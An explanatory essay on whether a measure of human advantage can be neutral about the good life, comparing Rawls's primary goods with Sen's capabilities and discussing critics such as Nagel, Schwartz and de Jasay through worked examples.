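# Primary goods and capabilities: can a measure of human advantage be neutral about the good life?

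## What a measure of advantage is, and three things "neutral" can mean

A measure of advantage is a rule for saying which of two people is better off, whether the question is about justice or about who has benefited from a policy. Governments and charities rely on such rules, and an AI system built to benefit everyone would need one too. Suppose a town has money left for one more grant. It can buy hearing aids for Ruth, a retired bus driver who can no longer follow a conversation in a crowded room, or a welding course for Tomas, who is out of work. The hearing aids would not raise Ruth's income, and the course would do little for Tomas except raise his. The council has to settle what counts as a gain before it can decide who would gain more.

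Philosophers and economists have proposed several measures of advantage. The American political philosopher John Rawls compared people by their shares of "primary goods", such as liberties, opportunities, income and wealth, which are useful whatever a person wants from life. The Indian economist and philosopher Amartya Sen preferred to compare "capabilities", the things people are really able to do and be. The American philosopher Martha Nussbaum drew up a list of ten capabilities. People disagree about how to live, often for good reasons, so all three had to face the worry that a measure favouring one way of living is a poor basis for laws that bind everybody.

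Economists call the comparison between Ruth and Tomas an interpersonal comparison, and many have treated it as a problem of evidence, because nobody can directly observe and compare two people's satisfaction. In his essay for Sen and Williams's collection *Utilitarianism and beyond* (1982), Rawls described the difficulty as moral and practical. Citizens have opposing views of what makes life worth living, yet they need to agree publicly on what counts as an improvement in anyone's situation. Measuring satisfaction perfectly would solve the economists' problem but not Rawls's, because the council would still have to decide whether to judge advantage by satisfaction.

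### The metric and the rule

Settling how people should share advantage takes a distributive rule as well as a metric. The rule might require equal shares, a minimum for everyone, priority for the worst off, or the largest total.

In *Equality of What?*, the 1979 lecture that introduced capabilities, Sen gives an example that shows how much the result depends on the rule. A disabled man gets half as much utility (the economists' word for happiness or satisfied desire) from any given income as a second person, whom Sen calls a "pleasure-wizard". In figures invented here for illustration, there are 100 units of income to divide, the pleasure-wizard's utility is the square root of his income, and the disabled man's is half the square root of his. Total utility is highest when the disabled man gets 20 and the pleasure-wizard gets 80, since at that point one more unit of income would add the same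 utility for either man. Equal utility requires giving 80 to the disabled man and 20 to the pleasure-wizard. Both divisions use utility as the metric and differ only in the rule. Sen adds that an index of capabilities, his own proposal, could likewise be used by someone who wants equality, someone who puts the worst off first, or someone who adds up gains.

Two councillors may also agree that the worse off should be helped first but disagree about the grant, because one measures income and ranks Tomas lowest, while the other measures what people can do in company and ranks Ruth lowest. They disagree about the metric, as do Rawls, Sen, Nussbaum and their critics when they argue about neutrality. Even a good argument that a society gives too little to its poorest members is irrelevant to that dispute.

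### Why happiness did not settle the matter

Happiness seems like the obvious neutral metric because it counts people's enjoyment the same whether it comes from opera or darts. Preference satisfaction, the extent to which people get what they want, has the same appeal. The pleasure-wizard example doesn't refute either metric, since a different distributive rule would avoid that result.

Other objections are to the metric itself. If only the intensity of a satisfaction matters, then the pleasure some people take in discriminating against others must be counted along with every other satisfaction, as Rawls complained in a passage that Sen quotes with approval. A person who cannot be content without fine wine would also have a claim to a larger income. But the objection that did most to move Sen away from utility concerns people who want too little.

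People who live with deprivation for a long time often lower their expectations. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Capability Approach* (2011) describes this as a way of coping, and cites research by Sen and a co-author on it. Philosophers call the resulting wishes adaptive preferences. Ruth may have stopped going to choir practice four years ago and now truthfully report that she does not miss it. She could score as high as her neighbours on a survey of life satisfaction. The survey would then give the council no reason to buy the hearing aids, and her case would look weaker the better she had adjusted to her loss.

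Sen returns to the disabled man but now supposes that he is no less happy than others overall, though he still gets less utility from each extra unit of income. A rule that maximises total utility will not help him, because money adds more to the total when it goes to others. A rule that equalises utility will not help him either, because his utility is already no lower than theirs. But he still cannot get about. Anyone who thinks he has a claim to help with moving around must base that claim on something other than his utility, however a rule combines his utility with other people's.

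Measures based on desire have the same problem. In their introduction, Sen and Williams point out that a person under a severely oppressive regime may lack the courage to desire freedom, or may never have had the experience that would prompt the desire. They also point out that one can believe a thing matters only if somebody wants it without believing that it matters exactly as much as people want it. Even the first belief, they note, has the odd consequence that a thing could have great value as long as someone wanted it even faintly, and none once that desire was gone.

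Sen offers several reasons why the disabled man in his example might be content. He may have a jolly disposition or low aspirations, or he may be religious, and expect a reward in the afterlife or accept his condition as a just penalty for misdeeds in an earlier life. Low aspirations are a plausible symptom of deprivation, but a belief in divine justice may be the centre of the man's life, and an official who dismissed it as a coping mechanism would be taking sides on a religious question. Sen's argument does not require the official to do that. It claims only that the man still needs help with moving about, whatever his contentment or his faith. This claim is fairly modest, but it commits the official to treating mobility as something that counts whether or not the man minds its absence. The problem of neutrality arises because somebody has to decide which things belong on the list of what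 counts in this way.

Sen thought that Rawls had gone too far towards treating happiness as irrelevant, and that a sensible judgement of how a person is doing could consider their pleasures and desires as well as whether they are hungry, cold or oppressed.

### Conceptions of the good, thin and thick

A metric is supposed to be fair to people who hold different conceptions of the good. Rawls (1985) gives the standard description of such a conception in *Justice As Fairness*. It contains final ends, which a person wants for their own sake. It also contains attachments to other people and loyalties to groups, so that their flourishing becomes part of the person's own good. And it includes a religious, philosophical or moral view of our relation to the world that makes sense of those ends and attachments. Ruth's conception might include her church, her grandchildren and her old trade union.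 A conception of the good is much more than a list of preferences, and a metric can conflict with any part of it.

Plato, Aristotle and the Christian tradition of Augustine and Aquinas, as Rawls reads them in his 1982 essay, held that there is one rational conception of the good, which all people would recognise so far as they were rational. On that view a neutral metric is pointless, because the task is to find the true account of the good life and measure how close each person comes to it. The liberal tradition, in which Rawls puts Locke, Kant and Mill, supposes that fully rational people can hold conflicting conceptions of the good that no common scale can rank. Whether a measure of advantage can be neutral is a problem only for those who accept something like this liberal assumption.

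Every metric, even so, needs some account of what is good for people, and accounts differ in how much they assert. A thin account keeps to very little, for instance that people with plans of any kind do better with the means to carry them out. A thick account names ends that belong in a good human life and gives them content. Nussbaum, in *Aristotelian Social Democracy*, works from the thick side: political institutions should develop citizens' capabilities and make sure that each citizen has access to the circumstances that good human functioning requires. (Rawls himself, who made "thin" a term of art here, used "full" as its opposite, for a theory of the good that may draw on principles of justice already settled. The contrast with "thick" is the more useful one for comparing metrics.)

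Accounts of the good can be more or less thin, and thinner ones give less guidance. Hardly anyone would object to an account on which people simply do better with more means for their plans, but it doesn't help the council with Ruth and Tomas, who need different means for different plans. If the council instead held that conversation and company are central to human life, it would have an answer at once, but it would have to explain that view to a resident who prizes solitude.

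### Three tests of neutrality

Most writing on neutrality concerns what a state does, and its distinctions need a little adjusting before they fit a way of measuring.

A metric has **neutrality of justification** when the reasons for adopting it do not assume that any conception of the good is superior. *Liberalism and Capabilities* (Lehning, 1990) quotes the philosopher Charles Larmore's version for states, under which a state should not promote a conception of the good life "because of its presumed intrinsic superiority".

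Lowry (2011), in *Perfectionism for Neutralists*, describes **neutrality of effect** as a ban on state actions that make any conception of the good more likely to flourish or die out. A metric is neutral in this sense if using it makes no conception easier or harder to live by than another.

Patten (2012), in *Liberal Neutrality*, has good examples of how the test of justification permits too much and the test of effect permits almost nothing. Suppose legislators establish the majority's church because they expect it to strengthen the authority of the state, with no opinion on whether its teaching is true. Their reasons are neutral in the required sense, yet the church gains an advantage over its rivals, and few people outside it would call the arrangement neutral. Even basic liberties fail the test of effect, because they make it harder for dull and unpopular ways of life to keep their followers,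 who are now free to leave. Liberals do not think they owe those ways of life any compensation. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Perfectionism in Moral and Political Philosophy*, defenders of neutrality generally mention neutrality of effect only to set it aside.

Patten's remedy is to ask whether the state's policies accommodate rival conceptions of the good equally, whatever the outcome. If a town opens a field to any team sport, softball and cricket players have the same rights to it, even if there are too few cricketers for a game. This standard is sensible for fields and taxes, but it is less useful for finding faults in a metric, because a council can apply the same measure to everybody and still judge some people to be badly off when they are doing well, or the reverse.

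A metric has **neutrality of ranking** when it never ranks a person higher where someone with a reasonable conception of the good would judge that person worse off, or the reverse. Suppose the council measures advantage by income because payslips are easy to check. That justification is neutral. Tomas takes the course, finds a job, and a year later drops to half time to look after his father, which he regards as the best decision he ever made. By the council's measure he is now worse off, but many reasonable people would say he is better off, so the metric fails on ranking. It may not yet have failed on effect, since merely recording the figures changes nothing for Tomas. But if the council cuts its support for carers to fund whatever raises measured income, his way of life becomes harder to keep up.

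How many rankings pass this test depends on which conceptions of the good count as "reasonable". The encyclopedia's main entry, *Perfectionism in Moral and Political Philosophy*, sets out a range of standards. On the strictest, a conception is reasonable only if its adherents would still hold it as they learned more and reflected on it critically. On the loosest, which the entry takes from Nussbaum, any conception produced by a person's effort to find meaning in life is reasonable. A looser standard lets more people veto a ranking, so fewer rankings survive. A defender of income or primary goods may also object that the test is unfair, since such an index was never meant to measure how well a life is going. Rawls makes an objection of this kind in 1982, when he denies that shares of primary goods measure anyone's psychological well-being or the success of anyone's ends. The objection has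 some force, but it limits what the index can be used for. A council that accepts it may talk about fair shares, but should hesitate to claim that it has made people better off.

Writers sometimes confuse these standards. Lehning begins with neutrality of justification, which requires that the case for basic institutions not rest on the superiority of any view of the good life, but then adopts the principle that the state should secure for everyone an equal ability to pursue the ideal of his or her choice. That principle is much closer to neutrality of effect. Lehning concludes that Sen's approach secures neutrality better than Rawls's does. This may be true of people's ability to live as they choose, but it leaves open whether one can justify a list of capabilities without ranking some lives above others.

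Three cases will test any metric on these points. A monk has given up his property and does not want it back. A wheelchair user lives on an average income. A family belongs to a religious farming community that ends its children's schooling at fourteen.

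## Rawls's thin theory of the good and how it yields primary goods

In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), Rawls argued that inequalities of wealth and authority are just only if they benefit everyone, and in particular the least advantaged members of society. To apply that rule, he needed a metric for identifying the least advantaged. He could not identify them by asking whose life was going worst, because the monk and the farming family would answer differently and he did not want to say which of them was right.

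Rawls argued for the rule by imagining people in an "original position", where they choose the principles that will govern the basic institutions of their society. They choose behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing their own class, fortune or talents, or even their own conception of the good. Rawls uses this hypothetical choice to screen out arguments that would appeal only to someone who knew such facts about themselves. A man who knew that he was rich might propose that taxes for welfare are unjust, and if he knew that he was poor he would probably propose the opposite.

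But hiding people's ends from them makes it hard for them to tell which principles would serve them. Ruth, for example, does not know whether she cares about choirs or motor racing. Rawls replies that she can still know something about what is good for anyone with ends to pursue, and the thin theory of the good is his account of what she can know. He kept the theory thin to avoid arguing in a circle. The people in the original position use the list of primary goods to choose principles of justice, so he could not use those principles to draw up the list.

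### Goodness as rationality

Rawls starts from an ordinary use of the word "good". A good watch has the properties that it is rational to want in a watch, given what watches are for, such as keeping time and not being too heavy to wear. What is good for a particular person also depends on her circumstances, abilities and aims, so a hearing aid that suits most people may be a poor one for Ruth if it whistles whenever a choir sings. Rawls then adds that the person's aims should be rational, which extends the account from objects such as watches to what is good in a life.

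Rawls's definition of goodness contains no moral ideas. In the revised edition of *A Theory of Justice* (1999), which barely changes this part of the book, he points out that we can call a man a good assassin without approving of what assassins do. He thinks this is as it should be, because moral ideas enter his theory later and in another way.

Rawls judges whether someone's aims are rational by considering them together, as a plan of life. He takes from the American philosopher Josiah Royce the idea that a person is a human life lived according to a plan. Such a plan is fairly detailed for the near future and sketchy after that. We know, for example, that we will want dinner next March, but not what we will order. Even a decision to let things come as they may counts as a plan. A plan is rational if it is consistent with certain principles of rational choice and if the person would choose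 it over the other plans that satisfy them after full and well-informed reflection, which Rawls calls deliberative rationality.

### Choosing between plans

Three of the principles seem to Rawls beyond dispute, at least for short-term choices such as a holiday. The principle of effective means is that we should achieve a given end using as few means as possible, or as fully as possible with the means we have. The principle of inclusiveness is that we should prefer a plan that achieves everything another would and something more. If we can do in Paris all that we wanted to do in Rome, and also see a friend, we should go to Paris. The principle of greater likelihood is that, when two plans have much the same aims, we should prefer the one that makes some of those aims more likely to be achieved and none less likely. If Paris has this advantage over Rome, we should again go to Paris. Rawls calls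 these "counting principles" because we apply them by comparing how many aims each plan achieves and with what chance, without considering how much anyone cares about each aim.

Inclusiveness is harder to accept for a whole life, where it favours the plan that develops more interests, provided that the person can satisfy them all. Someone may object that he does not have these extra interests and will miss nothing by never acquiring them. Rawls first suggests that happiness depends partly on the proportion of our aims that we achieve, which rises if we add an aim and achieve it. A person who has achieved three aims out of four, and then adds and achieves a fifth, goes from 75 to 80 per cent. But if she had already achieved all four, the figure stays at 100, and Rawls concedes that the argument then has no force. The monk, who wants little and has it, is in this position, so the case for inclusiveness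 in his life depends on Rawls's second reply, that people have a standing desire for wider plans because such plans draw on more of their abilities. Rawls defends this psychological claim separately.

The counting principles usually leave a person with several plans, none better than the rest, and she has to choose among them. Rawls follows the Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick in describing how she would choose under ideal conditions. She makes no errors of reasoning, knows the relevant facts, and vividly imagines carrying out each plan. She may look into where her desires came from, and give less weight to one that began as an overreaction to a period of severe deprivation. She does not care less about a year of her life merely because it is far off. Her good is what she would choose in those conditions. Nobody ever fully meets them, and Rawls does not blame a person who did her best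 with the information she had and was unlucky.

On Rawls's account, people can be wrong about their own good, and a well-informed friend might correct them, but only by appealing to what they would choose if they knew more. Rawls does not require them to deliberate. Someone who arrives at the right life by spontaneous inclination, without planning, has lost nothing. Under a thicker theory, an official could tell people that they were living badly even if they would still choose the same life with full knowledge of the alternatives. Rawls's theory gives the official no basis for doing that.

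### The man who counts blades of grass

So far the theory does not imply anything about what people will actually want, so Rawls adds a claim about motivation, which he calls the Aristotelian Principle. Other things equal, people enjoy using their developed abilities, and they enjoy it more as the ability grows or the activity becomes more complex. Someone who can play both chess and checkers will generally prefer chess. The principle does not imply that chess is better than gardening. Rawls pictures activities as forming chains, in which each activity uses all the skills of the one before it and some others. He thinks people tend to move up whichever chains they are on until the strain of learning outweighs the enjoyment. He calls this a tendency with exceptions, and he supports it informally with everyday experience, the play of children and animals, and a plausible evolutionary story.

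On Rawls's definition, a simple life is not necessarily a worse one. He imagines a man who is clever enough to earn his living by solving difficult mathematical problems, but whose only pleasure is counting blades of grass. We would look for an explanation, perhaps a neurosis that makes him avoid other people. But if this really is his nature, and nothing feasible would change it, Rawls accepts that counting grass belongs at the centre of a good life for him. The definition of a person's good does not depend on the Aristotelian Principle being true of that person, or of anybody. A perfectionist would say that the man is wasting his gifts, but Rawls's definition does not support that judgement.

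The Aristotelian Principle matters more in Rawls's account of self-respect, which he thinks is perhaps the most important primary good. A person with self-respect is convinced that her plan of life is worth carrying out and confident that she can carry it out. Rawls believes that people keep this conviction when their plans satisfy the principle and when others whom they esteem appreciate what they do. The standard is relative to each person's talents, and one community of shared interests is normally enough, so a darts team would do as well as an orchestra. But the man on the lawn is alone, and his pastime is far below his abilities. Rawls's definition of the good ranks his life no lower than anyone else's, but a sociable chess player meets Rawls's conditions for self-respect much better.

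### Why anyone would want the goods

People in the original position do not know whether they are chess players, monks or counters of grass. But they know that they have some rational plan, and that nearly every kind of plan requires freedom, opportunities and material means. Rawls therefore assumed that they prefer more of these things to less. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), he defined primary goods as what a rational man wants "whatever else he wants". He first listed rights and liberties, powers and opportunities, and income and wealth, and added self-respect later in the book. He called these social primary goods because institutions distribute them. Health and imagination are natural primary goods, which institutions affect less directly. He also assumed that the people choosing want as much as possible for themselves and do not envy those who get more.

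Rawls knew that "whatever else he wants" is not literally true. He allowed that when the veil lifted some people might find that, for religious or other reasons, they did not want a larger share, but he answered that nobody would make them take it. Suppose one set of principles would give a person an income of 30,000 and another would give her 20,000. She will be glad of the larger sum if she turns out to be like Tomas, and if she turns out to be like the monk, she can refuse the extra 10,000 and be no worse off than if nobody had offered it. Since she does not know which she is, she should choose the principles that would give her more. This reasoning is sound so long as she loses nothing by refusing, and living among people who have accepted the money does not itself make the monk's life harder.

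Rawls spends far more effort on the theory of rational plans than on the list of primary goods it is meant to support. He says the list should follow from goodness as rationality, together with the Aristotelian Principle and general facts about human wants, abilities and dependence on one another. He then declines to argue for the list, because the goods' claims to be on it "seem evident enough". Few readers will dispute that money and freedom from arbitrary arrest are useful. But Rawls left it unclear whether he was generalising about what people want, which anthropological evidence could prove wrong, or saying what people ought to be able to count on.

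### The changed argument of 1982

Rawls came to regard this as a serious weakness. In his preface to the revised edition, dated 1990, he admits that the original book was ambiguous about whether something is a primary good because of the natural facts of human psychology alone, or also because of a moral conception of the person that "embodies a certain ideal". He chose the second answer, which he had already set out in 1982 in "Social Unity and Primary Goods", his essay for the collection edited by Sen and Williams, and in a lecture, *The Basic Liberties and Their Priority*.

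The ideal is a citizen with two "moral powers". One is a sense of justice, the capacity to understand fair terms of cooperation and to act on them willingly. The other is the capacity to form, revise and rationally pursue a conception of the good. Rawls holds that citizens have "highest-order interests" in developing and using both powers, and a slightly lower-ranked interest in advancing whatever conception of the good they have at the time. The people in the original position are now representatives who look after these interests for citizens they know almost nothing about. Primary goods are what free and equal citizens need, and Rawls groups them under five headings, with a reason for each.

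1. **The basic liberties**, such as freedom of thought and liberty of conscience. Citizens need them to develop and exercise both moral powers.
2. **Freedom of movement and free choice of occupation**, with a real variety of openings to choose from. People need these to pursue their final ends, and to act on a decision to change them.
3. **Powers and prerogatives of offices and positions of responsibility.** They give scope to people's capacities for governing themselves and working with others.
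4. **Income and wealth.** These are all-purpose means, which people can exchange for what they need to achieve a wide range of ends.
5. **The social bases of self-respect.** Rawls means those aspects of basic institutions that citizens normally need if they are to have a lively sense of their own worth and pursue their aims with confidence.

Rawls's reason for including income and wealth would have fit in the 1971 book. The ideal of the citizen makes more difference to the liberties, as his treatment of property in the lecture shows. He counts a right to hold personal property as a basic liberty, because people could hardly develop or use the moral powers without some material independence. He does not count a right to own factories, or a right to share in the control of publicly owned ones, because he thinks the moral powers require neither. He had already left ownership of the means of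 production off the list of basic liberties in 1971, but now he could explain the omission without asking how many people would want such ownership.

Rawls argues more fully for liberty of conscience. A representative behind the veil cannot tell whether the person she speaks for belongs to the majority religion or to a minority like the farming community. She might gamble on the majority and accept principles that give minorities less freedom. Rawls replies that anyone willing to gamble in this way would not know what a religious conviction was. His argument protects the farming community's worship without assuming anything about whether its beliefs are true.

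Both works of 1982 reject the idea that one could draw up the list of primary goods by conducting a vast empirical or historical survey of the final ends people usually share and asking what means those ends require. Rawls thinks that there may be few such ends or none, and that any there are might be of no use to a conception of justice. He still relies on general facts about human needs and social life, but only "in the light of a conception of the person given in advance".

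One effect is that monks with no use for income would not be evidence against the list, since it is no longer a claim about what everybody wants. But this requires a premise that some people will dislike. A woman who regards her faith as something she received, and would never think of revising, may ask why anyone should measure her share by what people who revise their ends need. Rawls answers that he is describing how citizens should regard one another in politics, not offering an ideal for personal life. He does not claim that the premise is morally neutral. In a footnote to the lecture, he lists the belief that the original position is "intended to be morally neutral" among the misinterpretations he hopes to prevent.

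### A measure that anyone can check

Rawls wanted citizens to be able to settle disputes about who has less, which they can do only if they can all see what the metric measures. Primary goods are features of institutions, or of people's situations in relation to institutions. To find out whether a country guarantees liberty of conscience, citizens can read its laws and look at how officials interpret and enforce them. Income and wealth are harder to measure than they sound, as Rawls admits, but citizens can in principle establish who has more of them. Neither task requires inspecting anyone's state of mind. Rawls intended the index for judging basic institutions, not single grants like the town council's, but the council would find it convenient because it has records of Ruth's pension and Tomas's benefits but not of how much each of them minds their situation.

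In a footnote to his essay for Sen and Williams, Rawls uses symbols to contrast his view with utilitarianism. He writes the utilitarian comparison as *w = u(x, y)*, where *x* is a person's circumstances, including possessions and rights, *y* is everything about the person that affects satisfaction, from talents to final ends, and *w* is the person's well-being. His own comparison is *g = f(x, p)*, where *x* covers only primary goods, *g* is the person's index of them, and *p* describes a free and equal citizen able to cooperate with others over a complete life. The important difference is that *p*, unlike *y*, is the same for everyone. Two people with the same liberties, opportunities and income therefore have the same *g*, though one may be devout and cheerful and the other neither. To keep *p* constant, Rawls had to assume that everyone's health falls within a normal range, which Sen did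 not accept. The notation also does not show how difficult it is to weight one good against another in *f*.

### Expensive wines

The economist Kenneth Arrow had objected that such a metric ignores differences in people's needs and tastes. Rawls addressed the point about tastes with an example of two people who have equal incomes. One is content with milk, bread and beans, while the other is miserable without expensive wines and unusual food. By Rawls's metric they are equally well off, although they are not equally satisfied.

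Rawls accepts this description but denies that it is an objection. Citizens have some part in forming their tastes. The person who likes beans has presumably adjusted his preferences to the income he could expect, and it would be unfair to give him less in order to spare the wine drinker the consequences of poor foresight or self-discipline. Anyone who thinks it unreasonable to hold her responsible for her tastes must be treating her desires as cravings that simply happen to her. Rawls cannot see her that way, because he has already credited her with the power to revise her ends.

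Rawls describes a "social division of responsibility" in which citizens acting together are responsible for maintaining equal liberties and fair opportunities and for giving everyone a fair share of the other primary goods. Individuals and associations are responsible for fitting their aims to the means they can expect. Rawls says that wanting something very much gives nobody a claim to it, just as the strength of a conviction is no argument for its truth. He compares this with religious toleration, under which the intensity of a majority's dislike for a minority's worship doesn't count.

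The argument is convincing about wine, but less so when the expensive end is a religious duty, such as a long pilgrimage. In the lecture, Rawls describes religious and moral convictions as "non-negotiable, so to speak", and says that we cannot properly be persuaded to jeopardise their protection for economic gains. Yet a poor pilgrim must manage on the same share as everyone else. The two positions are consistent, because liberty of conscience forbids others to stop her but does not entitle her to the fare, though it would be odd to accuse her of poor foresight.

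The man who has learned to like beans also resembles Ruth, who has learned not to miss her choir, and the resemblance is awkward for Rawls. Her contentment seemed a poor guide to how she was doing because she had adjusted to a loss, yet Rawls treats the man's contentment as ordinary prudence. If the two cases differ, it must be because the man adjusted to a fair share. Rawls's division of responsibility does assume that society has done its part, so his argument gives no reason to tell the poor to want less where society has not.

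### The neutrality that Rawls claims

In the same essay Rawls imagines a society made up of two groups. One values gentleness and the contemplation of nature, while the other values self-discipline and enjoys risk, competition and rivalry. Each regards the other's way of life with distaste, if not contempt. No common standard exists for ranking the two ways of life, and a just society, as Rawls conceives it, does not look for one. He calls all conceptions of the good that are consistent with justice "equally worthy", meaning that they are "not evaluated at all from a social standpoint", rather than that anybody has measured them and found them equal. The lecture extends this to people who have never examined their beliefs and hold them on faith or out of custom. Rawls writes that they are not to be criticised for it.

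Rawls claims a form of neutrality of justification, in which the case for the metric may appeal to an ideal of free and equal citizenship but never to the superiority of one permissible way of life over another. He does not claim neutrality of effect, since he says only that primary goods serve "a sufficiently wide range of final ends", not that they serve all ends equally. The claim does not cover a person whose final end is the oppression of others, because no just society could accommodate that. Nor does Rawls say that a person with more primary goods has a better life. His theory still uses ideas of the good. *The Priority of Right and Ideas of the Good*, a later essay, names five of them, including goodness as rationality and primary goods themselves.

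## Whether primary goods favour some ways of life

Rawls held in 1971 that it is rational to want primary goods whatever else one wants. If that were true, a metric made of such goods could hardly favour one way of life over another. Others continued to use his claim after he stopped, including defenders of capabilities. The argument for it has four premises.

1. Nearly every rational plan of life needs some liberties, opportunities, income and wealth.
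2. Most plans will go further with more of these goods than with less.
3. Anyone whose plan has no use for a larger share can refuse it, and will then be no worse off than if nobody had offered it.
4. Principles that promise people larger shares make no other difference to how well a person can live by her own lights.

Someone who does not know her own plan of life should therefore choose the principles under which she can expect more primary goods, since a larger share would be better for her under some plans and worse under none.

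It is hard to deny that nearly every plan needs some of these goods. Even a monk needs food, shelter and the legal freedom to join an order, and the man who counts blades of grass needs legal access to a lawn. But this shows only that people need some of each good, whereas the metric ranks people by how much they have.

### Enough for the plan

The economist Anthony de Jasay attacks the preference for more primary goods in *Egalitarianism as Prudence*. Rawls wants the least advantaged to have as much as possible, not just enough. Yet he also says that people are not anxious to have more once they have enough to carry out their plans. De Jasay suggests that a plan of life might be like wanting to climb Piz Palü, a mountain in the Alps. Primary goods are the boots, and a climber who has one good pair gains nothing from another.

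Rawls could reply that a person behind the veil does not know whether she will want to climb one mountain or spend her life on expeditions, so it is prudent for her to ask for plenty of equipment. This is a fair answer about choice in ignorance, but it does not apply to real people, who know their plans. A climber who needs one pair of boots and owns three still ranks above one who needs one pair and owns one, though neither is better equipped for her mountain. In this case the index fails the test of neutrality of ranking, and Rawls has to rely on his 1982 statement that it does not measure how well anyone achieves their ends.

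### What the monk cannot refuse

Rawls thought that the monk would lose nothing by refusing a larger share, and he added in the 1971 edition that nobody would "suffer from a greater liberty".

Suppose again that one set of principles provides an income of 20,000 and a more generous set provides 30,000, but now for everyone in the monk's district. Under the more generous principles, the monk hands back 10,000, which leaves him with the same income as under the other set. But he cannot refuse the extra income of his neighbours, who each have 50 percent more. A field beside the monastery that would have sold for 100,000 may now sell for 150,000, and the order, whose savings are no larger, cannot buy it.

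Some of the monk's losses are unrelated to prices. The monastery needs novices, and young people who grow up where nearly everyone works for a higher income may find a vow of poverty harder to understand. A standing offer of money may also trouble a man who is trying to stop wanting it. But richer neighbours give more alms and pay for the hospital that treats the monks, and the vow may even mean more to him when he has more to give up. Whether the monk loses on balance depends on the society, but Rawls's argument requires that refusing money never leave anyone worse off, and sometimes it does. Rawls remarks elsewhere in the book that wealth beyond a certain point is more likely to hinder people than to help them.

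A person behind the veil might still sensibly choose the higher incomes, because poverty ruins far more plans than rich neighbours do. But she would be accepting a risk to the monk so that other people could gain, and primary goods would then be good for most people rather than for everyone, whatever they want. Rawls would not let her take such a risk with a religious minority's liberty of conscience. He can correctly reply that the monk's liberty is intact and only his surroundings have changed, but the argument did not take those surroundings into account.

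### The socialist and the larger income

In *Moral neutrality and primary goods* (1973), Adina Schwartz imagines someone who comes out from behind the veil of ignorance and discovers that she is a socialist. As Adrian Piper summarises the argument in *Rawls's Instrumentalism*, a chapter of *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume II*, people who prefer more primary goods to fewer will help to bring about a society based on a preference for more wealth, which the socialist could not accept. She can give away her own money, but she must still work under institutions that reward other people for acquiring it.

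Rawls has a good answer to part of this. The preference for more primary goods belongs to imaginary people in the original position, and he warns readers not to confuse their motives with those of real citizens. His principles allow a society to own its factories in common. The difference principle, his rule that inequalities must benefit the least advantaged, does not require continual economic growth. Rawls wanted to leave room for John Stuart Mill's idea of a stationary state, in which a just society stops accumulating capital. So people could live under his principles without caring especially about getting rich.

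The answer does not help the socialist when she has to choose between equality and a higher income. Suppose her society can either pay everyone 18,000 or pay the least advantaged 20,000 and the rest 40,000. The second option is possible because skilled people will produce more if they earn more. If people's other primary goods are the same either way, the difference principle favours the unequal society. The socialist would rather have 18,000 among equals than 20,000 in a society where talented people will not do their best for others without extra pay.

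The socialist may be as free of envy as the people in the original position. She cares about the terms on which people work together, which her income does not measure. Rawls could answer that large inequalities damage the social bases of self-respect, which he also counts as primary goods. But her self-respect may be undamaged, and she may still think that the equal society is a better place to live.

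### Ends that people cannot pursue alone

The American philosopher Thomas Nagel made a broader charge in "Rawls on Justice", a review of Rawls's book. He argued that primary goods are not equally useful for all conceptions of the good, so it is not equally fair to everyone to hide people's conceptions from them and have them choose principles by the size of their shares of these goods. In Piper's summary, the bias is towards individualism and against conceptions that depend on relationships between people.

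If Tomas wants to restore old motorcycles, he can use another 1,000 the same afternoon. Money alone won't give Ruth a choir, because she needs thirty other people who want to sing on the same evening. For most shared ends this is only an inconvenience, because freedom of association lets people find one another and pool what they have, as monks do. The problem is more serious for a man who believes that people can live well only in a town where everyone keeps the Sabbath. No share of liberty or income, however large, will give him that, and his neighbours' equal liberties will probably prevent it. If he had known his convictions behind the veil of ignorance, he would not have chosen principles by the size of his share of primary goods.

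Rawls cannot easily dismiss the complaint, because he says that people in the original position must consider what he calls the strains of commitment and must not make agreements they know they cannot keep. On Nagel's account, they may commit themselves to arrangements that violate their deepest convictions.

Piper notices that these objections, and several others from the same period, assume that the people in the original position are mature persons with memories and expectations, who will go on to live in the society they have chosen and may regret it. One could try to answer the objections by dropping this assumption. Rawls describes the people choosing as theoretically defined individuals, and says that anyone can enter the original position at any time by reasoning under its restrictions. In that case, nobody leaves the original position and discovers that she is a socialist. But real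 socialists and Sabbath-keepers would still have to live under the principles, and could ask why they should be bound by reasoning that ignored what they care about most.

### "Fairness to Goodness"

Rawls replied in "Fairness to Goodness" (1975), partly by arguing that wealth is more than private money. He understood it as legal command over exchangeable means of satisfying human needs and interests, which churches and other associations have as well as individuals. Wealth in this sense is useful even to the monk, who owns nothing, because his order needs land and buildings.

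Rawls replied to Nagel that any principles of justice will restrict the ways of life people may follow, and that the institutions those principles require will encourage some of the permitted ones and discourage others. Some conceptions of the good conflict directly with justice, for instance by requiring the degradation of another race. Others are permissible but fail to attract followers in a just society. Rawls's example is a religion that can survive only if it controls the state and practises effective intolerance. It would die out in his just society, and he denies that this would be unjust to its believers.

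With this reply, Rawls gives up any claim that primary goods serve all conceptions equally well. Critics must now show that the inequality is unjust, which is much harder because Rawls judges injustice by principles he derived using primary goods. His example of the intolerant religion is also an easy case for him, because that religion depends on wronging other people, while the monk and the socialist wrong nobody. If their ways of life decline, the cause will be something like the price of land or the pay of engineers.

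In 1975 Rawls wrote that if a conception of the good could not last under equal freedom and mutual toleration, one had to question whether it was viable and whether its passing was regrettable. This claim went further than he needed to go, and it comes close to judging the worth of ways of life by whether they survive. He later took a different view.

### Neutral in aim but not in effect

*Political Liberalism* (1993) restates Rawls's theory for citizens who disagree deeply about religion and philosophy. His considered position there is **neutrality of aim**. On basic questions of justice, the state must not do anything intended to favour a particular comprehensive doctrine, meaning a religious or philosophical view that covers most of life, and citizens generally must be able to endorse its institutions on public, political grounds. This is close to neutrality of justification, though it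 concerns the state's purposes as well as its reasons. Rawls rejects neutrality of effect as impracticable, because any society's institutions will influence which ways of life gain followers. He also does not claim that one can justify his principles without moral values, or with only thin ones such as impartiality and consistency.

Rawls takes the idea that there is "no social world without loss" from the historian of ideas Isaiah Berlin, who believed that there are more genuine values than any one society can accommodate. Rawls accepts that a just society will exclude some ways of life that realise such values in special ways. He now calls it too optimistic to suppose that only unworthy ways of life lose out.

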